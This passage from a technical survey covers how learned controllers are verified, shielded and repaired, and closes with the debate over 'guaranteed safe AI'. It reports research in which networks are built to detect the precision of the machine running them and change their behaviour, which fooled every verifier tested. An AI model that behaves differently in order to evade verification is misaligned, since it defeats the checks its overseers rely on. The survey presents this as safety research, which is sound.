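They applied this to a power converter with two state variables, current and voltage. They designed a robust MPC controller that tolerates any disturbance of up to 0.1 in its action, then trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons on 5,000 of its decisions. They found a worst-case error of 0.073. Because this error is below 0.1, the network behaves like the robust controller under a disturbance it can tolerate. From every state in which the robust controller has a feasible plan, the network satisfies the constraints and brings the converter into a small region around its target.

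An imitation of an ordinary MPC controller has no such allowance for error. One such network had a worst-case error of 0.24, but Schwan and colleagues still proved it stable using the cost argument that justified stopping the solver early. Suppose that the best plan from some state costs 100 and the network's first action costs 12. If some plan that begins with this action costs less than 112, the remaining cost after the first step is less than 100. A mixed-integer program checks whether this holds in every state. If it does, the cost keeps falling. However, they could certify only a very small set of starting states, because the method for finding that set was conservative.

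Verifying the network in advance is useful here because the converter needs a decision every 100 microseconds. An inexpensive microcontroller evaluated the second network in 22 to 27.5 microseconds, well within that limit.

The solving time grew exponentially with the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer. Sosnin and Tsay also found this kind of program hard to solve, using an MPC law that planned nine steps ahead. Even with exact limits, the solver finished within an hour for only 73 of 100 six-layer networks and 25 of 100 networks with a single layer of 60 neurons. Tighter limits helped less than in the previous test, probably because much of the difficulty came from encoding the MPC law.

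The error argument is also much less useful for discrete actions. An error of 0.07 in a converter's setting is harmless if the design tolerates 0.1, but a wrong on/off decision always has an error of 1.

### Properties of the network and of the closed loop

The rule "C runs above 150 MW" concerns only the network, but the power system's safety depends on the closed loop, in which each action changes the state that the network receives next.

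ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises the aircraft to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict". Its design relied on a very large lookup table, and researchers compressed an early prototype into 45 small neural networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proved properties of individual networks, such as that, within a given range of distances and speeds, a network does not report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

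Proving such a property doesn't show that a series of these advisories will keep two aircraft apart. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the closed loop. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory immediately and an intruder that flies in a straight line. Even under these favourable conditions, they found encounters that ended in a collision.

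One way to verify a closed loop is to calculate every state it can reach. A verifier starts with a box of initial states, bounds the network's actions over the box, applies the equations of motion and encloses the result in a new box. It repeats this for each step. If no box contains a forbidden state, the system is safe for the steps checked. The boxes also contain states that the system can't reach, and this excess builds up. In one of Sosnin and Tsay's examples, the network drove the system towards its target, so the true range of states shrank at every step. The exact bounds shrank too, but all the others grew exponentially.

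A certificate avoids following the system step by step. It is a function V of the state that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. Li and colleagues have the verifier test this condition for every state x in a box:

```
either   V(x) ≥ ρ
or       V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)   and   the next state is in the box
```

With κ = 0.1, a state with V = 50 must lead to one with V of at most 45. If the condition holds, the states in the box with V below ρ form an invariant set, and the system settles at the target from any of them. The first line exempts the other states, such as those near the corners of the box, from which the system may leave the box. Without this exemption, the test would often fail even when the certificate is valid.

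The function E used to guard the pendulum is a similar certificate, but it covers only the trusted formula. A network that has its own certificate doesn't need a monitor, as long as the real system behaves like the model.

### Certifying discrete proposals in advance

Zamponi and colleagues provide a guarantee for binary decisions without proving anything about a neural network. They build a decision tree that splits the possible states into regions and assigns one setting of the binary variables to each. During operation, a solver still computes the continuous values, but it never has to reject the tree's binary setting.

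Building the tree alternates between learning and checking. An initial tree learns from optimal solutions at sampled states. For each region, the logical solver Z3 then looks for a counterexample:

```
is there a state in this region for which no continuous values
satisfy the constraints, given this region's binary values?
```

If the region contains no counterexample, it is certified. If Z3 finds one, the program solves the problem at that state and at 20 others, half of them nearby, and uses the answers to split the region in two. It then checks both parts.

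In the three-generator example, a tree might begin with "A and B" for every demand from 70 to 180 MW. Z3 could return 170 MW as a counterexample. With new samples, the program might then choose "A and B" up to 153 MW and all three units above that. The upper region passes, but 152 MW is a counterexample in the lower region, so the program splits that region again.

The tests used two simulated vehicles that had to avoid a rectangular obstacle. The first has the minimum speed described earlier, and the second has inertia. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary decision tree and a random forest, which combines several trees, without any checking. Each method made proposals for 1,000 sampled states:

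| | Certified tree | Ordinary tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible, minimum-speed vehicle | 0 | 22 | 24 |
| At least 5% above the optimal cost, minimum-speed vehicle | 87 | 12 | 11 |
| Infeasible, vehicle with inertia | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| At least 5% above the optimal cost, vehicle with inertia | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The zeros agree with the proof, but the guarantee on the first vehicle came with a loss of optimality, since 8.7% of the certified tree's proposals were clearly suboptimal. Z3 checks only feasibility, so a region can pass with a poor choice. Fixing the binaries cut the median solving time by 92% for the first vehicle and 97% for the second.

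These problems are small, with two and four state variables and plans of three and five steps. The time Z3 needs to find an exact answer can grow doubly exponentially, and in practice it may never finish. The program then abandons the check, splits the region anyway and tries again, with no guarantee that this will end. It also stops if a region becomes too small or the tree too deep.

The method can't work if two settings are feasible in regions that touch but don't overlap, because the tree would have to place the boundary with infinite precision. This problem doesn't arise with the generators, because "A and B" works up to 150 MW and all three units work from 70 MW, so the tree can place the boundary anywhere between 70 and 150 MW.

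The certificate for the second vehicle also covers only speeds of up to 0.01 along each axis, although the vehicle may travel at up to 0.05. Full acceleration adds 0.01 per step, so a vehicle that starts from rest can leave the certified region in two steps. The 1,000 tests used separate states and did not follow the vehicle over time. For continuous operation, the controller would need a tree that covers an invariant set.

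### Repairing the controller or its certificate

If verification fails, retraining may fix the problem but can introduce new ones elsewhere. An engineer can instead look for a small change to the network. In *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023), Majd and colleagues used a mixed-integer program to choose new weights for a network so that its outputs satisfied safety constraints. Raising the constant in the generator network from 0.8 to 1.5 is a similar repair. It removes the failure at 170 MW but also raises the score at every other demand. Changing the weights of a larger network can likewise affect states unrelated to the failure.

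In a closed loop, the action that needs to change may come several steps before the failure, as when the robot sped up too close to the wall. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, which searches backwards for such actions. It works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and apply one fixed action in each.

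ReachECO calculates the reachable states step by step until some of them would lead to a violation. It then tries other actions in the cells containing those states. If none works, it goes back one step and looks for an action there that keeps the system safe for one step longer. Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver chooses one action per cell to satisfy all the requirements while trying to stay close to the original controller. The resulting patch changes the controller only in the repaired cells. Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller the method certifies is safe in the model, and that the method always stops. If it tries every action, it finds a repair whenever there is one that the verifier's approximations can confirm.

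They tested it on three simulated tasks:

- In adaptive cruise control, ReachECO repaired all five controllers in 19 seconds on average and certified them for unlimited time. It knew only which states count as a collision and tried only full braking as an alternative. The repairs changed 12.6% of the controller's cells on average. Further training with another method left every controller with some unsafe runs.
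- In a spacecraft docking task, the repair of the least safe controller changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.
- A simulated car had no accidents in 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier could not certify its controller. Changing 39 cells took 42 seconds and was enough for a certificate. The original controller may have had rare failures that the runs missed, or it may have been safe all along and the verifier's boxes too large.

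All three tasks have few state variables. The search takes a lot of computation when a mistake leads to failure only many steps later, unless the engineer already knows some of the states from which failure is unavoidable.

A controller can also need repair because its surroundings have changed. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with a controller that has a valid certificate and then add a new obstacle. They keep the old certificate outside a box around the obstacle and fit a new one inside the box. They first adjust only the certificate, by solving a linear program. If that fails, they adjust the controller and the certificate together inside the box, and as a last resort they retrain both there. A verifier must also check the steps that cross the edge of the box, because two certificates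 that are valid separately may not be valid when combined.

The method succeeded with all five new obstacles in four simulated benchmarks, while retraining from scratch failed in most cases. Where retraining worked, the local repair was 17.3 times faster on average. The controllers' rewards fell by 16.2% on average. A repair takes tens of seconds on average, so a moving robot would need other protection in the meantime. Lv and colleagues recommend their method for lasting changes, such as a new obstacle in a mine, and consider shields better for obstacles that soon disappear.

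### Rounding errors in verified networks

A verifier usually treats a network as a formula with exact real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, where the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating point, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, while doing the subtraction first leaves 1. Two processors can therefore get different outputs from the same weights and input if they add in different orders.

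Jia and Rinard (2021) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point errors can invalidate a verifier's answer. They searched near the limits of what one verifier had declared safe and found inputs that changed an image classifier's decision. They also constructed a network for which another verifier gave wrong results.

A verifier can allow for rounding in its own calculations and still miss the rounding in the deployed network. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that change their behaviour when they detect a particular precision or order of operations on the machine running them. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

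Both studies deliberately looked for failures, so they don't show how often rounding affects an ordinary controller. An engineer can reduce the risk by requiring a margin. The corrected generator network has a score of at least 0.5, so an error of a millionth can't turn off C, but it could if the lowest score were a ten-millionth. A margin doesn't help against a network designed to amplify small errors.

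Another solution is to use a controller without floating-point arithmetic. Kresse and colleagues repair controllers that are circuits working directly on bits, and the patches become part of the circuit. The verifier can therefore analyse the exact controller that will run, although it still needs a model of how the car moves.

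## When the checker's model does not match the real system

A proof about a controller relies on a model of the system, and the model can be wrong. In the three-generator example, the program lists unit A's maximum output as 100 MW. Suppose a worn part now limits A to 85 MW, but nobody has updated the program.

| Units on | Maximum output in the model | Real maximum output | Demand of 120 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
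| A, C | 130 MW | 115 MW | 5 MW short |
| A, B | 150 MW | 135 MW | Met |
| A, B, C | 180 MW | 165 MW | Met |

If a network proposes units A and C, the solver finds outputs of 100 and 20 MW and accepts the proposal. Even an exact certificate checker would confirm the plan, since it satisfies every constraint in the program. In operation, the two units deliver 115 MW instead of the planned 120 MW.

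The plan for A and B also requires 100 MW from A, so its outputs are wrong. But B can make up the difference by rising from 20 to 35 MW, which raises the cost for the hour from $3,300 to $3,450. The on/off decision still works, and only the output levels have to change.

An engineer may know only that A's maximum is between 85 and 100 MW. The checker can then require a choice to meet demand at every value in that range, though the outputs may differ from one value to the next. Extra capacity never makes a choice infeasible here, so testing 85 MW is enough. The check rejects the choice of A and C and accepts the choice of A and B.

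This caution has drawbacks when A is working normally. At a demand of 140 MW, A and B could meet demand for $3,900, but the check allows for only 135 MW from them and so requires all three units, which cost $4,200. Between 165 and 180 MW, the check rejects every choice.

### Six premises behind the guarantee

The argument for a checked controller is short. The solver approved the action, so the action satisfies the constraints in the model, so the real system stays out of forbidden states. The last step depends on six premises:

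| Premise | Example of a failure | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The measured state is close enough to the true one | A sensor overstates the distance to a wall | Allow for the largest possible error before checking |
| The model includes every behaviour the system can show | Unit A delivers 85 MW instead of 100 | Check a range of behaviours and monitor whether the system stays within it |
| The constraints capture what safety requires | A schedule meets demand but overloads a power line that the program omits | Run approved plans through a more detailed simulation |
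| The solver is right and finishes in time | A loose tolerance lets a plan cross an obstacle | Check the plan separately and keep a fallback ready |
| The approved action is the one executed | A generator receives the command to start but doesn't | Measure the result and keep enough reserve |
| A safe continuation exists | The next hour needs a unit that should have started an hour ago | Require plans to end in an invariant set |

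Most of the work on solvers and certificates supports only the fourth premise.

A solver can't test whether the constraints are complete, because it has no information about hazards that the program omits. Someone has to find those hazards by other means. If a detailed simulation shows an overloaded line, the engineer can add a constraint that rules out schedules that overload it, but this helps only with hazards that the simulation includes.

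Failures of execution are easier to plan for, at least in a small system. If B might fail to start, scheduling only A and B no longer guarantees 120 MW, since A alone can supply only 100 MW. Running all three units covers a failure of either B or C and costs $400 more. No choice covers a failure of A, because B and C together can supply only 80 MW. The operator would have to buy power elsewhere or disconnect some customers, and the program includes neither option.

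### Allowing for measurement error

A small measurement error can make a correct check useless. The robot in the earlier example needs at least three free cells before the wall to stop in time at a speed of 3, and at least one at a speed of 2.

The robot is moving at 3 with five free cells ahead, but its sensor reports six. A network proposes keeping this speed. The filter approves because, according to the sensor, this leaves three cells. It actually leaves two, so the robot will hit the wall whatever it does next. If the filter had subtracted one cell from the reading, it would have rejected the proposal and slowed the robot to 2.

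Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2022), in *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems*, build this kind of allowance into a predictive safety filter. A program called an observer estimates the state from noisy measurements and updates a bound on its own error at every step:

```
new bound = decay factor · old bound
            + allowance for disturbances
            + allowance for the gap between expected and actual measurement
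```

The last term makes the filter more conservative after an unexpected measurement. Brunke and colleagues prove that the system stays within its limits if the initial estimate and the disturbances remain within known bounds.

### How errors grow along a plan

A filter also has to allow for errors that haven't happened yet. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by ρ and adds a new disturbance of at most w. After n steps, the error is at most

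```
ρⁿ · (error now)  +  w · (1 + ρ + ρ² + ... + ρⁿ⁻¹)
```

With w = 0.1 and an exact measurement at the start, the bound depends heavily on ρ:

| Steps ahead | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.59 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 2.00 | 5.73 |

An initial measurement error of 0.2 would add another 0.52 to the ten-step bound for ρ = 1.1, for a total of 2.11.

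The usual remedy is constraint tightening, which moves every limit inwards by the error bound for that step. If the bound is 1.59 and the rule is "x ≤ 4", the plan has to satisfy x ≤ 2.41. The real robot can then deviate from the plan by up to 1.59 and still obey the original rule.

For discrete decisions, tightening can remove a whole option. The obstacle in the earlier example covers y from 2 to 5, and the workspace begins at y = 0, so the gap below the obstacle is 2 units wide. With an error bound of e, the planned position must be at least e above the edge of the workspace and at least e below the obstacle, which is possible only if e is at most 1. With ρ = 1.1, the bound is 0.95 after seven steps and 1.14 after eight. The solver can therefore plan to use the gap at most seven steps ahead, even though the real robot might have got through easily after that.

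Designers can keep the bound small by correcting deviations during execution. In the filter from Brunke and colleagues, a simple feedback law steers the real system back towards the plan, which brings ρ below 1. Such a law needs actions it can adjust slightly, such as generator outputs, which can vary while the schedule's on/off decisions stay fixed. If every action is an on/off choice, the error may keep growing until the next decision.

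All of this assumes that someone knows w, the bound on the prediction error. An engineer might record 1,000 prediction errors and use the largest as the bound. If the errors are independent draws from one distribution, there is an even chance that a larger one will occur in the next 1,000 decisions, which take 100 seconds at ten decisions a second. Adding a safety margin to the largest recorded error lowers the risk, but the data alone don't show how large the margin should be.

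### Testing whether the model still fits

A controller can also monitor for signs that its model is wrong. ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, derives runtime tests from a verified model. One test checks whether the model allows the change between successive measurements. Another checks whether the model allows the controller's decision. As long as the system passes, the safety proof for the model also applies to the real system. If a test fails, the controller switches to a fail-safe action.

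In the corridor example, the shield assumes that the cart moves at most one cell per step. A test of this assumption would compare the cart's last two positions and raise an alarm if the cart had moved farther, for example from cell 4 to cell 2. The alarm would come early enough to keep the robot in the bay if it was already there, but if the robot was in cell 2, the alarm would come at the same time as the collision.

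A monitor can also miss a fault because the system hasn't yet been in a situation that reveals it. While unit A runs at 80 MW, its behaviour fits a model with a maximum of 100 MW. The fault appears only when the schedule calls for more than 85 MW, which may be when the power is needed most. An operator can find it earlier by testing A at full output when the other units can cover a shortfall.

The controller still needs an action after a test fails. Nathan Fulton and Platzer addressed this in 2018 with a method they call justified speculative control. While observations fit the model, a learning agent may choose only actions that the proof covers. When observations stop fitting, the proof is no longer a reason to prefer those actions, so the agent may try others. Its training can reward it for returning to conditions that the model describes. This makes sensible use of what the agent has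 learned, but nothing guarantees safety while observations do not fit the model.

For cars, the assumptions also cover the surroundings. A University of York post on world models for autonomous systems argues that a vehicle must detect changes such as worsening visibility, less reliable sensors and unexpected road conditions, and work out what they mean for safe operation. Lower visibility, for instance, shortens the distance at which the sensors can detect an obstacle, which reduces the highest safe speed.

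### Recovering when the filter has no solution

A predictive safety filter can fail completely after a small modelling error. If an unexpected gust pushes the system slightly beyond the states from which a safe backup plan exists, the filter's optimisation problem has no solution, so the filter returns no action when the system is most at risk.

The simplest fix is to let the plan exceed the limits and to minimise the total excess. The problem then always has a solution, but the system may never return within its limits. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) trace this to the shifting argument, because with fixed limits the shifted plan can have the same total excess as the old one.

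They solve the problem by making the limits slightly stricter for each further step of the plan. Suppose the limit is 10 and the planned positions are 10.0, 10.3, 10.1 and 9.5. The controller applies the first action, shifts the plan and adds a last position of 9.3:

| Limits for the four positions | Excess of the old plan | Excess of the shifted plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.4 | 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 + 0 = 0.4 |
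| 10, 9.9, 9.8, 9.7 | 0 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.7 | 0.3 + 0.2 + 0 + 0 = 0.5 |

With the stricter limits, every position moves one place forward and meets a slightly looser limit than before, so the total falls. The optimal new plan is at least as good.

To handle plans that can't reach the terminal set in time, Wabersich and Zeilinger also define a function that is positive outside the terminal set and that some allowed action always reduces. The filter first computes the smallest total excess, which includes the function's value at the end of the plan, multiplied by a large weight. It then searches for the action closest to the network's proposal that keeps the excess at or below this minimum. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the excess shrinks towards zero from any state in a region they can compute, if no further disturbances occur.

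A simulation tested the method on a car that should stay within 2 metres of the centre line at about 5 metres per second. The filter predicted the car's motion 2.5 seconds ahead, in 50 steps of 0.05 seconds. All runs that started at the edge of the recovery region returned to the safe set.

A guarantee of recovery is weaker than a guarantee of safety, because the car may cross a limit on the way back. That is acceptable if the limit is a painted line with a hard shoulder beyond it, but much less so if it is a wall. The proof also depends on the model being accurate while the system recovers.

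The theory allows any closed and bounded set of actions, including a finite list of on/off choices, but both examples in the study use continuous actions. Discrete actions would require a different method for constructing the terminal function, because the standard one relies on a control law that varies smoothly with the state.

### Shields that learn the probabilities

For probabilistic shields, a model error can be a wrong probability. In the corridor, moving the robot to cell 1 carried a risk of p², where p is the chance that the cart moves left in a given step. With p at 25%, the risk is 6.25%. Suppose the designer doesn't know p and has to estimate it from observations:

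| Cart moved left | Estimate of p | 95% interval for p | Risk by the estimate | Highest risk in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times in 20 | 15% | 3.2–37.9% | 2.3% | 14.4% |
| 500 times in 2,000 | 25% | 23.1–27.0% | 6.3% | 7.3% |

After 20 observations, a shield that uses the estimate would allow the move at a risk threshold of 5%, although the true risk is higher. A shield that uses the worst value in the interval blocks it. At a threshold of 10%, the worst-case shield still blocks the move after 20 observations, although the true risk is below the threshold. After 2,000 observations, it allows the move.

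*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a guarantee for a whole run. The shield starts with a budget for the total probability of a violation and, at every step, divides what remains among the possible next states. This prevents risk from building up across decisions, as it does when a threshold applies to each decision separately. If the true probabilities lie within the learned intervals, every policy the shield permits stays within the budget. If the abstraction keeps enough detail, the shield also permits every policy that would be safe for all probabilities in the intervals.

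The method requires information about which transitions are possible, because no number of observations can prove that an event never happens. The designer must either list the possible transitions or assume a minimum probability for each one. For example, if a cart moves two cells in at least 1% of steps, 299 observed steps have at least a 95% chance of including such a move. If the cart makes that move only once in a million steps, the 1% assumption is false and the shield may not protect against it.

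Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shields on a streaming task, a grid world and a version of Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields kept violations below the limit in every setting where the researchers could build them, while shields based on point estimates often failed when samples were scarce. With few samples, the robust shields earned less reward, and on one version of Pacman the intervals were at first too wide to construct a shield. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the proof is better evidence against rare violations than the tests are.

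The samples came from a simulator that could start from any state. For a real machine, a designer would have to trust the simulator or collect the data in operation, where trying every action in every state could be dangerous. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies how to learn the transition probabilities during operation. The shield starts out cautious, and a program recomputes it from new data every 1,000 episodes. The method needs a list of the possible transitions and an environment that doesn't change.

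A cautious shield can block the actions that would show it is too cautious. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose a random action in 5% of steps, including actions the shield forbids. This leaves the agent without full protection while it learns, which may be tolerable for a delivery robot in an empty warehouse but not for a power grid.

The results also depend on how far ahead the shield looks. In one task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows it for 100 steps. In another, it visits checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing. The table gives the share of unsafe episodes under the final policy:

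| Steps ahead | Unsafe, two roads | Unsafe, gravity well | Reward, gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.24 |

On the two roads, a shield that looked up to 75 steps ahead was no better than no shield. Near the gravity well, an unshielded agent crashed in 99.2% of episodes, so even a short lookahead helped. However, the agent lost most of its reward as the shield became safer.

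In a third task, an aircraft that sometimes failed to follow its instructions had to avoid another aircraft. The final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although the shield's risk threshold was 5%. The shield often found no action within the threshold, so it allowed the least risky ones. The intervals also made unexplored routes look dangerous, which kept the agent on the first tolerable route it found. Updating the shield more often made this worse, and with updates every 250 episodes the unsafe share rose to 12.9%.

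### When the solver's model is a neural network

Some systems are too complicated to write equations for, so researchers train a network to predict the next state and give that network to the solver. In *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2021), Wei and Liu do this for a simulated vehicle. They encode every neuron with a binary variable, as when verifying controllers, and a mixed-integer solver finds the best action that the safety rule allows.

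To avoid model mismatch, Wei and Liu simulated the vehicle with the same learned network that the solver used. In these simulations, the solver followed reference paths with an average error below 0.00000001, and the vehicle completed all 100 collision-avoidance tasks without a violation. Wei and Liu warn that the same actions may be unsafe on the real dynamics. A decision took between 0.4 and 1.2 seconds on average, depending on the network, which is slow for a moving vehicle.

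An exact solver can make the effects of a learning error worse. Suppose 100 settings of a chemical reactor all actually produce 49 units, one less than required, and a learned model is wrong by 2 units up or down with equal probability. It predicts 51 for about half of the settings. A solver that looks for the cheapest setting with a predicted output of at least 50 can choose only from the settings that the model overestimates. If a setting were chosen at random instead, the model would have an even chance of correctly ruling it out.

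Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, counter this by adding a margin to the learned constraint. One model predicts the output and another predicts how large the error is likely to be. For a minimum output of 50, the constraint becomes

```
predicted output − q · predicted error ≥ 50
```

The method sets q by conformal prediction. For each of 200 points not used to train either model, it divides the actual error by the predicted error. It then sorts these ratios from smallest to largest and, for a target of 90% coverage, takes the 181st as q. If q is 1.8 and the predicted error is 2, the margin is 3.6. The solver would then reject a predicted output of 53, because 53 − 3.6 = 49.4 is below the required minimum, and accept 54.

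In 100 reactor problems, solutions found with the margin met the true requirement at least 90% of the time for every type of model the researchers tried. Without it, no type reached 90%. The margin made the solutions about 7% more expensive on average than those of a heuristic that combines many models, but the solver found them about 100 times faster.

The guarantee assumes that, among truly feasible points, those that pass the tightened constraint are no more likely than others to have an unusually large error. This is hard to check, and it may not hold because an optimiser searches for extreme points. Ovalle and colleagues found that it held approximately in their tests, but acknowledge that it could fail if the solver tends to pick points in regions where the error estimates are poor. They also note that a weak model can need such a large margin that no solution is left.

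Even when the assumption holds, a microgrid controller that makes 48 decisions a day with a 90% guarantee could violate the true constraint about five times a day. A conformal margin is therefore more useful for a limit that the system can briefly exceed without damage than for one it must never exceed.

### What the tests ran on

None of the six studies in the table tested its method on a physical machine. Simulations can still reveal something about model mismatch if the simulated system differs from the checker's model.

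| Study | Main assumption behind the guarantee | What the tests used as the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Brunke and colleagues | Errors and disturbances have known bounds | Simulated mass on a spring with uncertain dynamics |
| Wabersich and Zeilinger | No further disturbances during recovery | The checker's own equations, starting outside the limits |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | The true probabilities lie in the learned intervals | Simulated tasks with probabilities unknown to the checker |
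| Brorholt and colleagues | The environment is static and its possible transitions are known | Simulated tasks with probabilities unknown to the checker |
| Wei and Liu | The learned network is accurate | The learned network itself |
| Ovalle and colleagues | Passing the constraint doesn't favour points with large errors | Reactor equations, and a second network for a task about food baskets |

The two shield studies and the reactor test give the most useful evidence because their checkers used models that were wrong. But the researchers chose the kind of error. The shields had wrong probabilities for a correct list of possible events, and no unlisted event occurred. The microgrid comparison described earlier had no mismatch between the model and the system.

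A physical test would add delays, wear and faults that the simulator leaves out. The results should include how often the measured behaviour left the range that the checker assumed, because a month without an accident could be due to calm weather rather than a correct range.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend the same design to far more capable AI systems, under the name "guaranteed safe AI". *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* summarises the proposal as a combination of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which correspond to the checker's model, its constraints and the solver. The verifier has to prove that the AI system meets the specification in the world model, and others must be able to audit the proof.

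The British government's research agency ARIA funds related work through its Safeguarded AI programme. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme has £59 million and aims to have many AI agents model and verify critical software and software-controlled physical systems. One group of its projects develops languages for describing world models and their uncertainty. Alessandro Abate, a co-author of the robust shielding study, leads a project on certifying AI agents.

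Supporters don't claim that the world model has to be exact. ARIA describes the goal as a sound over-approximation, meaning a model that includes everything the real system might do and possibly more. The range of 85 to 100 MW for unit A is an example, and it was precise enough for the checker to accept A and B. Supporters concede that engineers rarely use formal proofs today, but argue that the effort is worthwhile because future attackers will be much more capable and AI systems with better mathematical skills will make the models and proofs easier to write.

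Critics doubt that anyone can build such models for most of the hazards that matter. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of formal rules. He adds that even with the rules, it would be very difficult to measure the starting conditions accurately enough for strong guarantees. He therefore doubts two premises in the table, the model and the measured state.

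Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving an AI system can't cause biological harm would require a model of how arbitrary molecules affect the human body. Hatfield-Dodds points out that biologists don't know what much of human RNA does, and considers such a model far beyond the state of the art.

A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objects instead that advocates use well-understood, closed domains to show that the approach is feasible, but cite the risks of general AI systems to show that it is important. The commenter also rejects the claim that over-approximations can be both sound and informative for non-trivial safety properties.

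If the engineer in the generator example can't rule out a complete failure of A, a sound range for its maximum output is 0 to 100 MW. No choice meets a demand of 120 MW without A, so the checker rejects every choice. The model is correct and the proofs are valid, but the checker no longer helps anyone run the grid. A useful guarantee needs a range wide enough to include the true value and narrow enough to leave some choices the checker can accept. Engineers can find such a range for a generator by measuring its output, but nobody has shown how to find one for the effects of an unknown molecule or a persuasive message.

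AI systems have become much better at mathematics, which makes proofs easier to find. This progress helps less with the premises about measurement and behaviour, because those depend on observations of the real system. For example, reasoning about the program could not have shown that unit A had a worn part.

The two sides disagree less about software, where the code itself supplies much of the model. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write formally verified programs and tools, but doesn't accept this as a substitute for other work on AI safety. One reason is that a developer who limited AI to such tasks would lose out to developers who offered general-purpose systems.
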